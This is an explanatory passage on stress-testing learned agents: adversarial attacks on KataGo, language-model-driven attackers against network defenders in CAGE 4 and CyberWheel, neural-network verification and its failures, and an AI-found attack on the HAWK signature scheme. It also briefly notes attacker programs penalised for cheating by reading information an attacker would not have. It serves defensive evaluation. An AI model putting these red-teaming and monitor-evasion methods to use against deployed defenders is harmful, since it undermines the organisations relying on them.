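A failed attack can easily give false reassurance. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did relatively badly against the victims they had trained to beat, which could have suggested that those victims were robust. But the ninth adversary later beat every one of those victims, even when the victims searched deeply, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training. Similarly, at 4,096 visits the fresh adversary won only 4 percent of games against the final victim, while the ninth adversary, which had about five times as much training, won 59 percent.

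A defender can conclude from a failed attack only that this method, from these starting points and with this much compute, did not beat the policy more than a certain share of the time. That is useful if a real attacker has a similar budget. The result is more convincing if the same procedure succeeds against an undefended version, because otherwise a bug in the attack may explain the failure. It also helps to start several adversaries from different points, as the gift attack shows, and to check whether their win rates were still rising when training stopped.

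A successful attack shows that a policy is unreliable under the attack's threat model, but the policy can still be useful. KataGo remains an excellent tool for reviewing ordinary games, in which nobody is trying to lure it into building a ring.

A defender who repairs the weakness should train a new adversary against the repaired policy, because in all of these experiments, beating the old adversary showed little about whether the policy could withstand a new one. The repair can also weaken ordinary play. After nine rounds of adversarial training, the hardened program lost 66 percent of its games against the version of KataGo it had started from, when both used 4,096 visits.

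## Testing learned network defenders against attackers that adapt

Researchers found the Go attacks by training an opponent against one fixed program. Network defenders are rarely tested this way, because researchers usually score them against a single scripted attacker.

### CAGE 4 and CyberWheel

CAGE 4 is the most demanding version in a series that began with a single subnet, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026). It simulates a military network. The attacker enters through a contractor's undefended network and tries to reach a headquarters and two deployed networks, which five blue agents defend together. Each episode lasts 500 steps, and the number of machines and their weaknesses vary between episodes. The team loses points when users can't work or reach a service, when the attacker disrupts a service, and whenever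 an agent orders a Restore. Rice and colleagues found that a team that does nothing scores about −6,593.

The standard attacker tracks its progress on each machine it has found, from discovery to full control. It picks its next action using fixed probabilities for that machine's stage.

CyberWheel is a newer simulator whose developers first tried to extend the CAGE 2 software. They started over partly because its attackers were inadequate and its network was inflexible, according to Hicks and colleagues. CyberWheel's attacks follow ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. The defender places decoys and earns points when the attacker wastes effort on them, so a good score is a large positive number.

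Rice and colleagues examined the CAGE 4 leaderboard and the 2026 papers that compare new systems with its two reference defenders. The leaderboard and both papers that rank defenders base their rankings only on tests against the standard attacker. The competition's organisers also tested the best four teams against stealthier and more aggressive attackers, but later papers cite the leaderboard without mentioning those results.

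### Changing the script

The simplest improvement is to test the defender against a scripted attacker it did not train on. McFadden and colleagues did this with the direct attacker B-line and the wandering attacker Meander, and also trained and tested defenders on a mixture of the two. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, and a perfect score is 0.

| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against the mixture |
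|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| The mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

McFadden and colleagues conclude that training against a mix of attackers makes a defender more robust and gives the best score on the mixed test. The second claim is weak, because the defender trained on the mix scored −60.2 on that test and the one trained only against B-line scored −61.4, a gap well inside the confidence intervals.

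The separate scores are more informative. An attacker who can choose would use Meander against the B-line defender, which scores −104.1 against it. The defender trained on the mixture scores −79.2 against its worse script, so mixed training did improve the worst score. But the defender trained only against Meander has almost the same worst score, −79.0, and the mixed defender did worse against each script than the defender trained only on that script.

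Editing an attacker's script can hurt a defender far more than replacing it with another script. Wrecker, the attacker that Rice and colleagues adjusted by hand, moves faster than the standard one and returns more often to machines it already holds. Besides harming KEEP, as described earlier, it lowered the score of the other reference defender, H-MARL Expert, from −136 to −843.

### An attacker written by a language model

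Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, trained an attacker for each of five learned defenders. Their system, Trident, works in a loop:

1. One language model summarises the log of an earlier attack.
2. A second model, the planner, which has 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and writes a plan.
3. A third model turns the plan into a program.
4. The program attacks the defender in the simulator, and a fixed set of rules calculates a reward from the log.

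Only the planner learns. It writes eight plans for each summary, and training makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely. The reward gives points for progress, such as taking control of a machine, and deducts them for failed actions and programs that don't run. It also deducts points if a program tries to cheat by reading information that an attacker wouldn't have.

Masukawa and colleagues also tested the untrained planner and a plain reinforcement-learning attacker that chooses one action at a time. The table gives the defender's mean score, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

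| Defender | Scripted attacker | Plain reinforcement learning | Untrained planner | Trident | Fall under Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, a graph network (CAGE 4) | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert (CAGE 4) | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 | 541% |
| HMARL4, a related design (CAGE 4) | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL, five separately trained agents (CAGE 4) | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 | 903% |
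| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 | 99% |

All five defenders did much worse against Trident than against the script they are normally tested on. The four CAGE 4 defenders ranked in the same order against both, so the script was of some use for comparing them, but it was a very poor guide to how much damage an attacker could do.

### Decoy avoidance

The scripted attacker in CyberWheel attacks decoys as readily as real servers, which is why the defender's usual score is so high. Trident's attacker could not look up which machines were decoys, but it learned to judge from a machine's behaviour when it was probably a decoy, and to move on.

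Masukawa and colleagues present this as a strategy that the system discovered by itself. It did find the method, but the aim of avoiding decoys came from its reward, which included a penalty for attacking them. When the researchers removed the penalty, the attacker went after decoys repeatedly and both sides' rewards rose, because CyberWheel counts damage to a decoy as a success for both attacker and defender. Someone who looked only at the attacker's reward would have concluded that the attacker was becoming more dangerous.

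The result means that a decoy's value depends on how well it passes for a real machine. A defender's score against an attacker that never checks for decoys does not measure this.

### How to read the Trident results

Masukawa and colleagues report that Trident degrades the four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628 percent. Each percentage is the points lost divided by the size of the defender's original score, so a defender that starts near zero can fall by a huge percentage. H-MARL Expert lost 717 points, or 541 percent, while HMARL4 lost 1,301 points, or 138 percent. Adding up the four defenders' scores before calculating the percentage gives 376 percent instead of 628. The 99 percent for CyberWheel is on a different scale because its score starts positive, and a positive score has fallen by 100 percent when it reaches zero.

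The plain reinforcement-learning attacker did at least as well as Trident in CyberWheel, where it lowered the defender's score to −66. It did poorly in CAGE 4, even though it trained for 4 million simulator steps and Trident trained for 1.2 million. Against HMARL4, it did much less damage than the scripted attacker. An attacker could in principle do about as well as the script by copying it, so the training failed to find a stronger attack that was available, and the result is not evidence that HMARL4 is robust.

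Hand-editing was surprisingly competitive. The released H-MARL Expert policy scored −850 against Trident and −843 against Wrecker, or −883 on average over six repeats with Wrecker. The comparison is not exact, because the two teams ran different episodes and Rice and colleagues borrowed Trident's format for describing an attacker. Trident did much more damage than Wrecker against KEEP, but Masukawa and colleagues had retrained KEEP, so they attacked a slightly different policy.

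Even Trident's results are only lower bounds on what an attacker could gain, because its programs changed only parts of the scripted attacker's behaviour. In CAGE 4 they changed how it chose targets and actions and how it processed its observations, and in CyberWheel they changed only how it chose targets. Masukawa and colleagues found a stronger attacker by accident when they removed the step that lets the third model repair faulty programs and trained three attackers against H-MARL Expert. Two did less damage than the full system, but the third attacker lowered the defender's score to −1,358. The researchers treat this run as an outlier that shows how unstable training becomes without repairs. That is a fair judgement of the training method, but −1,358 is the figure to use for the defender's worst case.

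The defenders were also frozen, as in the Go attacks, so the results do not predict how a long contest would go if the organisation noticed the attacks and retrained its defender.

### New actions for the attacker

Trident's attackers used actions that the simulators already allowed. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) adds two new actions for the attacker in CAGE 2: flooding a machine with traffic, and a stealthy break-in that monitoring detects 10 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

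They trained attackers against a CAGE 2 version of KEEP and against CardiffUni, which won the original competition. Some attackers learned from the benchmark's standard reward, and others from a reward based on a behaviour tree, a branching plan in which conditions determine the next step. Under this second reward, the attacker earned points for each stage of progress towards the critical server. The table shows the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted that server. B-line and Meander never disrupted it against either defender.

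| New actions | CardiffUni, standard reward | CardiffUni, staged reward | KEEP, standard reward | KEEP, staged reward | KEEP after retraining, staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| Stealthy break-in | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% | 8% |
| Both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% | 0% |

The most worrying result is CardiffUni's against an attacker with no new actions. CardiffUni won the competition and always protected the server against both scripts, but an attacker with the same actions as the scripts disrupted the server two-thirds of the time. KEEP withstood that attacker and failed only when the attacker had new actions.

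The attacker's reward affected the results almost as much as its available actions did. With both new actions available, the attacker trained on the standard reward disrupted KEEP's server in 15 percent of steps, and the one trained on the staged reward did so in 63 percent. A trained attacker may therefore perform poorly simply because its reward gave it too little guidance.

### Retraining and joint training

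Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two scripts. With both new actions available, its score against the learned attacker rose from −894 to −40. Its scores against the scripts fell slightly, from −14.9 to −21.2 against B-line and from −16.8 to −18.8 against Meander.

The KEEP experiment tested the retrained defender only against the attacker it had just practised on, not a new one. In Go, programs that had learned to beat one adversary often lost to the next. The experiment shows that KEEP can learn to stop a known attack using few resources, but not whether a new attacker would get past it.

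Retraining can also achieve much less, and can even leave a defender worse at stopping the attacker it trained against. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker with three seeds. The average gains were 72, 109 and 26 points, for a defender that was losing more than 1,100 points. When they trained and tested against a milder version of Wrecker, one run gained 70 points and the other two lost 52 and 124.

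Joint training goes further by letting both sides learn, as in the hide-and-seek game. Hicks and colleagues recommend it where feasible because it exposes the defender to more varied attacks. Potteiger and colleagues describe earlier work by Kunz and others, who extended Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim to train both sides and found that the learned defenders greatly reduced the attacker's progress. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) similarly extends CAGE 4, which was built to train only defenders, to train both sides. It examines whether either side's peak performance is lower when both improve together than when one improves alone.

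Scores from joint training are hard to interpret because a defender's score can fall when the defender gets worse or when the attacker gets better. After joint training, a defender still needs testing against attackers from outside that training run.

### Defenders built for change

Some designs aim to handle changes to the computer network without retraining. Most neural networks take a list of inputs with a fixed length and order, so adding a machine to the computer network can make the policy unusable. Potteiger and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wolk and others in which reordering the machines or changing a few connections could make a defender perform much worse. KEEP avoids this problem by treating the computer network as a graph and applying the same calculation to every machine and its connections. According to Potteiger and colleagues, it maintains its performance on networks larger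 than those it trained on.

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which introduced KEEP, also tests it against "sleepy" versions of B-line and Meander that were not used in its training. These represent human attackers, who work more slowly than scripts. But KEEP lost more points to Trident than any other CAGE 4 defender did, so its ability to handle unfamiliar networks did not protect it from an attacker it had not been trained against.

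Another approach is to keep several policies and switch between them. In earlier work on CAGE 2, Potteiger, Samaddar and others built defenders around a behaviour tree. The tree checks for signs that the attacker has changed its behaviour, then switches to a policy trained for the new behaviour. RedSwitch, an attacker described in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026), is a suitable test because it starts as Meander and changes to B-line after a random number of steps.

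Switching should help when the defender has a policy for the new behaviour. It helps less against an attacker unlike any the defender has a policy for, or one that imitates a familiar attacker to trigger the wrong policy. CardiffUni has a simpler switch, a hand-written rule that chooses between one policy for B-line and one for Meander. It lost badly to an attacker that followed neither script, but the experiment did not establish that the switch was the cause, because CardiffUni and KEEP differ in many other ways.

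### A minimum test protocol

These results suggest a minimum set of tests for a learned network defender:

1. **Write down the threat model.** Include tampering with the defender's alerts if that is realistic. Hicks and colleagues note that FARLAND, an early simulator, already had attackers that did this.
2. **Fix the defender and how it chooses actions.** Rice and colleagues found that KEEP scored −187 when it drew actions at random from its policy's probabilities, and −552 when it always took the most probable one.
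3. **Report each scripted attacker separately.** Include one that changes strategy partway through and a slow one. An average can hide the script that does the most damage.
4. **Edit the scripts by hand.** Make them faster, more persistent or more focused on valuable machines. This takes little computing, and against H-MARL Expert it worked about as well as training a language model.
5. **Train attackers by at least two methods, with several seeds and more than one reward.** Discard any search that does worse than the script. Keep the single most damaging attacker, and score it again on new episodes so that luck doesn't inflate the result.
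6. **Add an action that the defender has never met.** The stealthy break-in is a good model, because real attackers also acquire new tools.
7. **Measure the harm as well as the score.** Record how long the critical server was down and how often the defender interrupted users. Charges for Restore orders made up 41 percent of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker but only about 7 percent against Wrecker, so the same number of points can mean very different amounts of damage.
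8. **Run enough episodes.** Over 100 episodes against Wrecker, KEEP's average had a standard error of about 32 points. Reducing that to 10 would take roughly 1,050 episodes.
9. **After any retraining, train new attackers and run the old ones again.** The old ones reveal whether the defender has forgotten how to stop them.

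## Proving properties of a learned policy

A search for damaging opponents can fail because the policy is sound or because the search was too weak. A proof avoids this uncertainty for one precisely stated property, because it covers every input in a chosen range.

### Writing a specification

Marzari and colleagues give an example specification for a robot that reads distances to nearby objects and moves forward, left or right. The robot should never move forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. The input range contains the readings for that obstacle, plus or minus the sensor's error. The condition is that the network scores left or right higher than forward.

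A verifier is a solver that checks whether a policy meets a specification. If it finds an input on which the policy violates the specification, this counterexample is easy to confirm by running the policy on that input.

Some useful properties of a network defender involve two decisions. For example, one more alarm should never make the defender respond less strongly. Checking this means running the same neural network on two related inputs. The standard format for specifications could not express such a property directly until its second version came out in 2026.

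### Interval bounds

Suppose a small defender decides whether to isolate a host from two readings between 0 and 1. The first, x, measures how unusual the host's outgoing traffic is, and the second, y, measures how busy its processor is. The network calculates

h₁ = max(0, 2x − y)

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)

f = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5

and isolates the host when f is positive. Units such as h₁ and h₂, which replace negative numbers with 0, are called ReLUs and are very common in neural networks. The specification is that f is positive whenever x is between 0.5 and 0.8 and y is between 0.1 and 0.4.

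The simplest method pushes these ranges through the network one step at a time:

1. The lowest value of 2x − y is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the highest is 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5, so h₁ is between 0.6 and 1.5.
2. x + y − 1 is between −0.4 and 0.2, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.2.
3. f is therefore at least 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and at most 1.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.

A lower bound of −0.3 neither proves that f is always positive nor provides an input for which f is negative. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x to be 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x to be 0.8.

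### Branch and bound

Splitting the range of x at 0.6 and 0.7 limits this mismatch. The range of y stays the same.

| Range of x | Lowest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The bound is positive in all three parts, which together cover the whole range, so this proves that f is positive throughout. Branch and bound automates the procedure. The program calculates a bound for each part, sets aside the parts where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. It can also try individual inputs in the remaining parts to look for a counterexample. The choice of split matters because a single cut at 0.65 would give a bound of exactly 0 in both halves, which doesn't show that f is positive.

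A verifier can also split a ReLU into its two cases. In this range 2x − y is always positive, so h₁ is 2x − y and needs no split. When x + y is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and f is 2x − y − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. When x + y is more than 1, f simplifies to 1.5 − 3y, which is at least 0.3. Together, these two cases also prove the property.

Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. A verifier can bound h₂ from above across the range with a straight line, here (x + y − 0.6)/3, instead of a single maximum value. Because the line accounts for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same x, the lower bound on f improves from −0.3 to −0.1. That is still not a proof, but with this method one split at 0.65 is enough to complete it.

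The computation required can grow extremely quickly with the size of the network. If each of n ReLUs could be in either case, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Splitting the inputs can cause similar growth, since cutting each of 30 inputs into three ranges gives about 200 trillion parts. Marzari and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

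Many real problems are much easier than the worst case, because most ReLUs stay in one case throughout a narrow range, as h₁ does here. Difficulty also depends on how the network performs its calculation. One program, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but is harder to verify. (A decision tree is easier to verify because its cases are already written out.)

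### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Aircraft collision avoidance was an early test of these methods. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to networks with ReLUs. It split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs and five possible advisories. Verifying a property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

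These networks are now a benchmark in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, and the competition grew to 30 in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, won in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or about 94 percent. The table shows some of its results.

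| Task | Parameters in the network | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
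| Image classification with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet-16 was the largest network but not the hardest to verify. Some of its questions let only a single pixel change, so the range of inputs was very narrow. The transformers had less than a thousandth as many parameters, but more than a third of their questions remained unsettled, partly because transformers contain calculations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. A defender built on a large language model is far larger than any of these networks. The planner in Trident, for example, has 7 billion parameters, about 90,000 times as many as these transformers.

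The CAGE 2 observation has 52 bits, whereas several of the benchmarks have thousands of inputs. Current tools can probably check a single decision by an ordinary feedforward policy with so few inputs.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. In the main track, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 verifiers for at least one answer. Agate had 955 penalties, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 penalties, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These totals include both false claims of proof and faulty counterexamples, so they don't show how often a verifier claimed to have proved something untrue.

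The scoring can also miss false proofs. In most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance, so a claimed proof counts as correct unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT came tenth overall and received penalties on other benchmarks. Its transformer result may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most questions with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

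Another entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when a search through sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are not proofs. It still got full marks on two benchmarks because its answers were correct.

Two benchmarks address this problem with questions that have known answers or hidden counterexamples. In the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty. Someone who needs to rely on a proof should therefore run at least two independently written verifiers, preferably including one that produces a proof another program can check. The verifiers' independence matters more than who wrote the code. Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second and had no penalties.

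Rounding is a subtler source of error. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds numbers. This hardly matters when the lower bound is 0.1, as in the isolation example, but it could if the bound were 0.0000001.

### Policies that act many times

Reachability analysis extends a proof from one decision to a series of them. It starts with a set of possible states, calculates every state that could follow under the policy, and repeats this at each step. If none of the resulting sets contains a forbidden state, the policy is safe for the number of steps analyzed.

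The calculated sets are usually somewhat too large, for the same reason that the first bound on f was too low, and the excess compounds with each step. If each step widened the bounds by only 1 percent, they would be about 145 times too wide after the 500 steps of a CAGE 4 episode. The sets would then probably include forbidden states that the policy could never reach.

A certificate proves a property of a policy without following each step of an episode. Suppose that in the office network, the attacker can reach the factory server only from the file server and takes at most one machine per turn. The policy restores the file server whenever its alarm is on, which a verifier can confirm by checking four observations. The certificate is the statement "the file server is clean whenever the attacker is about to move". This is true at the start. Whenever the attacker takes the file server, the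 alarm goes on and the policy restores it before the attacker's next turn. The statement therefore stays true however long the episode lasts, and the attacker never reaches the factory server.

In a robot or an aircraft the state is a set of continuous numbers, and a suitable certificate is harder to write by hand. Researchers can instead train a second network, B, that gives each state a number. A verifier must then prove that:

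- B is at most 0 in every starting state
- B is more than 0 in every forbidden state
- if B is at most 0 now, it will still be at most 0 after the policy's next action

If a safety certificate's conditions all hold, the system stays out of forbidden states indefinitely. A learned certificate may be wrong, so its conditions must be checked. One benchmark in a 2026 verification competition contained 12 questions about learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The best verifiers proved the property in six and found counterexamples in the other six.

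The third condition also requires a model of how the system responds to an action. In another benchmark, for a small drone, this model was itself a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. A proof of stability therefore applies to that approximation, and a real drone may move differently.

Many network-defense policies need memory to cope with missed detections, which makes them harder to verify. A policy with memory can respond differently to the same observation depending on earlier ones, so a verifier must consider which memories could arise. Marzari and colleagues list verifying such policies as an open problem, along with verifying policies that face a strategic opponent.

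### Proofs with an attacker in the model

When an opponent chooses some of the moves, the proof has to cover all of its choices. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, do this for network defence by treating it as a game in which the two sides take turns. The method marks every state from which the attacker can force a violation:

1. Mark every state that already violates the safety requirement.
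2. If it is the attacker's turn, mark the state if at least one allowed move leads to a marked state.
3. If it is the defender's turn, mark the state only if every move leads to a marked state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to mark.

If the starting state is unmarked, a safe defence exists against everything the attacker may do. In the office network, the starting state stays unmarked because the defender can always restore the file server in time. If the attacker could move twice in a row, it could take the file server and then the factory server. The method would then mark the starting state and so prove that no defence works, which no amount of training could establish.

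This proof is about the game and doesn't show that a particular neural network plays safely. It does provide a list of safe actions in each unmarked state, which a shield can enforce.

Hsain and Almuhammadi certified a reference network and four variants as defensible. They then trained attackers and defenders against each other, restricting the defenders to safe actions. In two variants with nearly identical formal measurements, the average share of clean hosts was 22.7 percent in one and 80.7 percent in the other. Both met the safety requirement, but the first would be much worse for an organisation.

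The method assumes that both sides see the whole state and that every action has a predictable result. It also has to list the states. Each host in the model has five possible statuses, so a network of 13 hosts, as in CAGE 2, would have about 1.2 billion combinations before counting whose turn it is.

One way to reduce the number of states is to verify a simplified model. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to apply model checking, an automated search through all possible sequences of states, to a defender restricted by a learned map of cause and effect. According to the paper, the guarantees depend on that map being correct and do not amount to exhaustive verification of the real environment.

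### PATROL

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, aimed for a much broader guarantee, that no adversarial policy could push a trained policy's average score below a certain floor. They first explain why repeated adversarial training can fail even in matching pennies. In this game, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If the first player always shows heads, the second player, the adversary, learns to show tails. The first player then retrains to show tails, the adversary switches to heads, and the cycle can continue forever without reaching the equilibrium, in which both players choose at random.

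PATROL keeps a pool of policies for each side, with two per side in the main experiments. In each round, every policy trains against whichever opponent in the other pool does best against it. The researchers' theorem is that this process approaches an equilibrium. In the notation used earlier, if π\* is the trained policy and a\* is its partner on the other side, then for any attacker a:

V(π\*, a) ≥ V(π\*, a\*) − ε

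The error ε shrinks towards 0 as the number of training episodes grows.

The theorem assumes a two-player zero-sum game in which both sides observe the state and act simultaneously. It also assumes the score changes smoothly with the policies and each training update is small enough. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold for turn-based games such as Go and poker, and that the guaranteed win rate may be low. In the game where one robot tries to run past another, the trained policy for one side won only 24 percent of games against its partner, so its guaranteed win rate can't be higher than that. The theorem also describes the long-run limit of training, and doesn't calculate ε for a finished policy.

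The proof is doubtful because it derives an inequality for one small training update, then applies it to the equilibrium, which may be far from the current policy. That step normally requires the score to be concave, with a simple, single-peaked shape, but the theorem is supposed to hold without concavity.

One of the paper's own test games illustrates the problem. The first player picks x to make

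x³ − 9x² − 2x³y²

as small as possible, and the second picks y to make it as large as possible, both between −50 and 50. Guo and colleagues give the equilibrium as x = 6 and y = 0, and report that PATROL finds it. The result there is −108. But if the first player switches to x = −50, the result is −147,500, which is far better for that player. With these ranges, the point is stable only against small changes, so it is not an equilibrium in the sense that the guarantee needs.

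The experimental evidence is better. The researchers attacked PATROL's policies with two methods in six more complex games, including simulated robot sports and StarCraft II. The adversaries generally won less often than against policies trained by self-play, although there was no clear difference in sumo between four-legged robots. On average, the adversaries also did no better than the policy's own training partner. PATROL is a promising way to train a policy, but anyone relying on the result should still test the finished policy by attacking it. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) later proposed another provable defence, which allows for attackers who only partly control the opposing agent.

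### What a narrow proof is worth

The proof about isolating a host covers values of y up to 0.4. When y is above 0.5, f is negative whatever the value of x, so an intruder who kept the processor busy with harmless calculations could send out any amount of unusual traffic without being isolated. The proof would still be correct, because it does not cover those values of y.

Attackers can also do things the model leaves out. The certificate for the office network fails if the monitoring misses a break-in, and the stealthy break-in that Potteiger and colleagues added to CAGE 2 is designed to go undetected. A guarantee for two players doesn't cover a third. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained apparently neutral bystanders to interfere with other agents' tasks. The bystanders reduced their victims'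 win rates by 87 to 96 percent on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80 and 40 percent in two driving scenarios.

Even so, a narrow proof can rule out a whole class of failures that testing can't. For example, a proof might show that a defender always acts while the factory server's alarm is on, whatever the other 51 bits of a CAGE 2-sized observation are. No combination of false alarms on other machines could then make the defender ignore that alarm. An attacker would have to suppress the alarm or get around the defender's response, so the organisation would know where to concentrate its effort.

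This suggests that a specification should let inputs that an attacker can influence take any value, and set narrow limits only on those that the attacker can't easily change. If the designers of the isolation policy had let y vary from 0 to 1, a verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0.5 and y = 0.6, for which f is −0.3. They could then have corrected the policy before anyone exploited it.

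A verifier can also look for every input that causes a failure, which is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues compare methods on a small collision-avoidance policy. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region, while an approximate one found 90.8 percent of it in 12.8 seconds. The approximate map would be useful for retraining, but an attacker could still exploit the policy with a single input from the remaining 9.2 percent.

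Some faster methods prove only that a violation is unlikely when inputs vary at random. This may be enough for sensor noise, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the input. In that case, the proof has to cover every input the attacker can produce, and the organisation has to check separately that its monitoring and network behave as the proof assumes.

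## Checking what the system produces instead of the system

Sometimes a system produces something that a user can check separately, such as an input that crashes a program, a forged signature or a mathematical proof. The user then doesn't need to trust the system or understand how it found the answer. Proving something about a policy, by contrast, requires analyzing the neural network itself, however large it is.

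To check a crashing input, the user runs the program on it, usually with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory. To check a forged signature, the user runs the public verification algorithm. For a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. These checks usually take far less effort than finding the answer, and they give the same result whether the answer came from a person, a neural network or luck.

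### The HAWK signature scheme

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the schemes in use today. In May 2026 it became one of nine candidates in the third round of a standards process run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the agency's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK at the time.

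HAWK's secret key is a set of short vectors that generate a lattice, a regular grid of points. The public key gives the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, but not the vectors themselves. In a simplified version with two dimensions, the secret key might be the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key would then contain their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. A forger needs to find any pair of whole-number vectors that gives 5, 2 and 3. By trying small numbers, the forger would soon find (1, 2) and (1, 1), which work just as well as the original pair. But HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for real use, has 1,024 dimensions, so trial and error is hopeless.

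### How the attack works

The best attack known before 2026 looked for short vectors in one block of dimensions at a time. The computation it needs depends mainly on the size of the block and, by a common estimate, doubles with about every 3.4 extra dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, found that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of HAWK's lattice could work in a lattice with half as many dimensions. A symmetry moves the lattice's points onto one another without changing any distances, but nobody knew how to find a suitable one.

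Claude Mythos Preview, a language model made by Anthropic, found a way. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the attack in three steps:

1. Use the public key to build a second lattice, which for HAWK-512 has 512 dimensions instead of 1,024.
2. Find the shortest vectors in this second lattice. Two of them encode the symmetry, and a simple test picks them out.
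3. Use the symmetry and van Gent and Pulles' shortcut to recover a set of vectors that matches the public key.

According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, mostly without human help. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. He or she mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

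### What halving the key strength means

Cryptographers say a scheme has b bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2ᵇ operations. Halving the bits therefore reduces the work to its square root, not to half. For example, a scheme that falls from 100 bits to 50 goes from about 10³⁰ operations to about 10¹⁵.

| Version | Block size before | Block size after | Cost before | Cost after, upper limit | Cost after, heuristic estimate |
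|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 2¹⁴⁷ |
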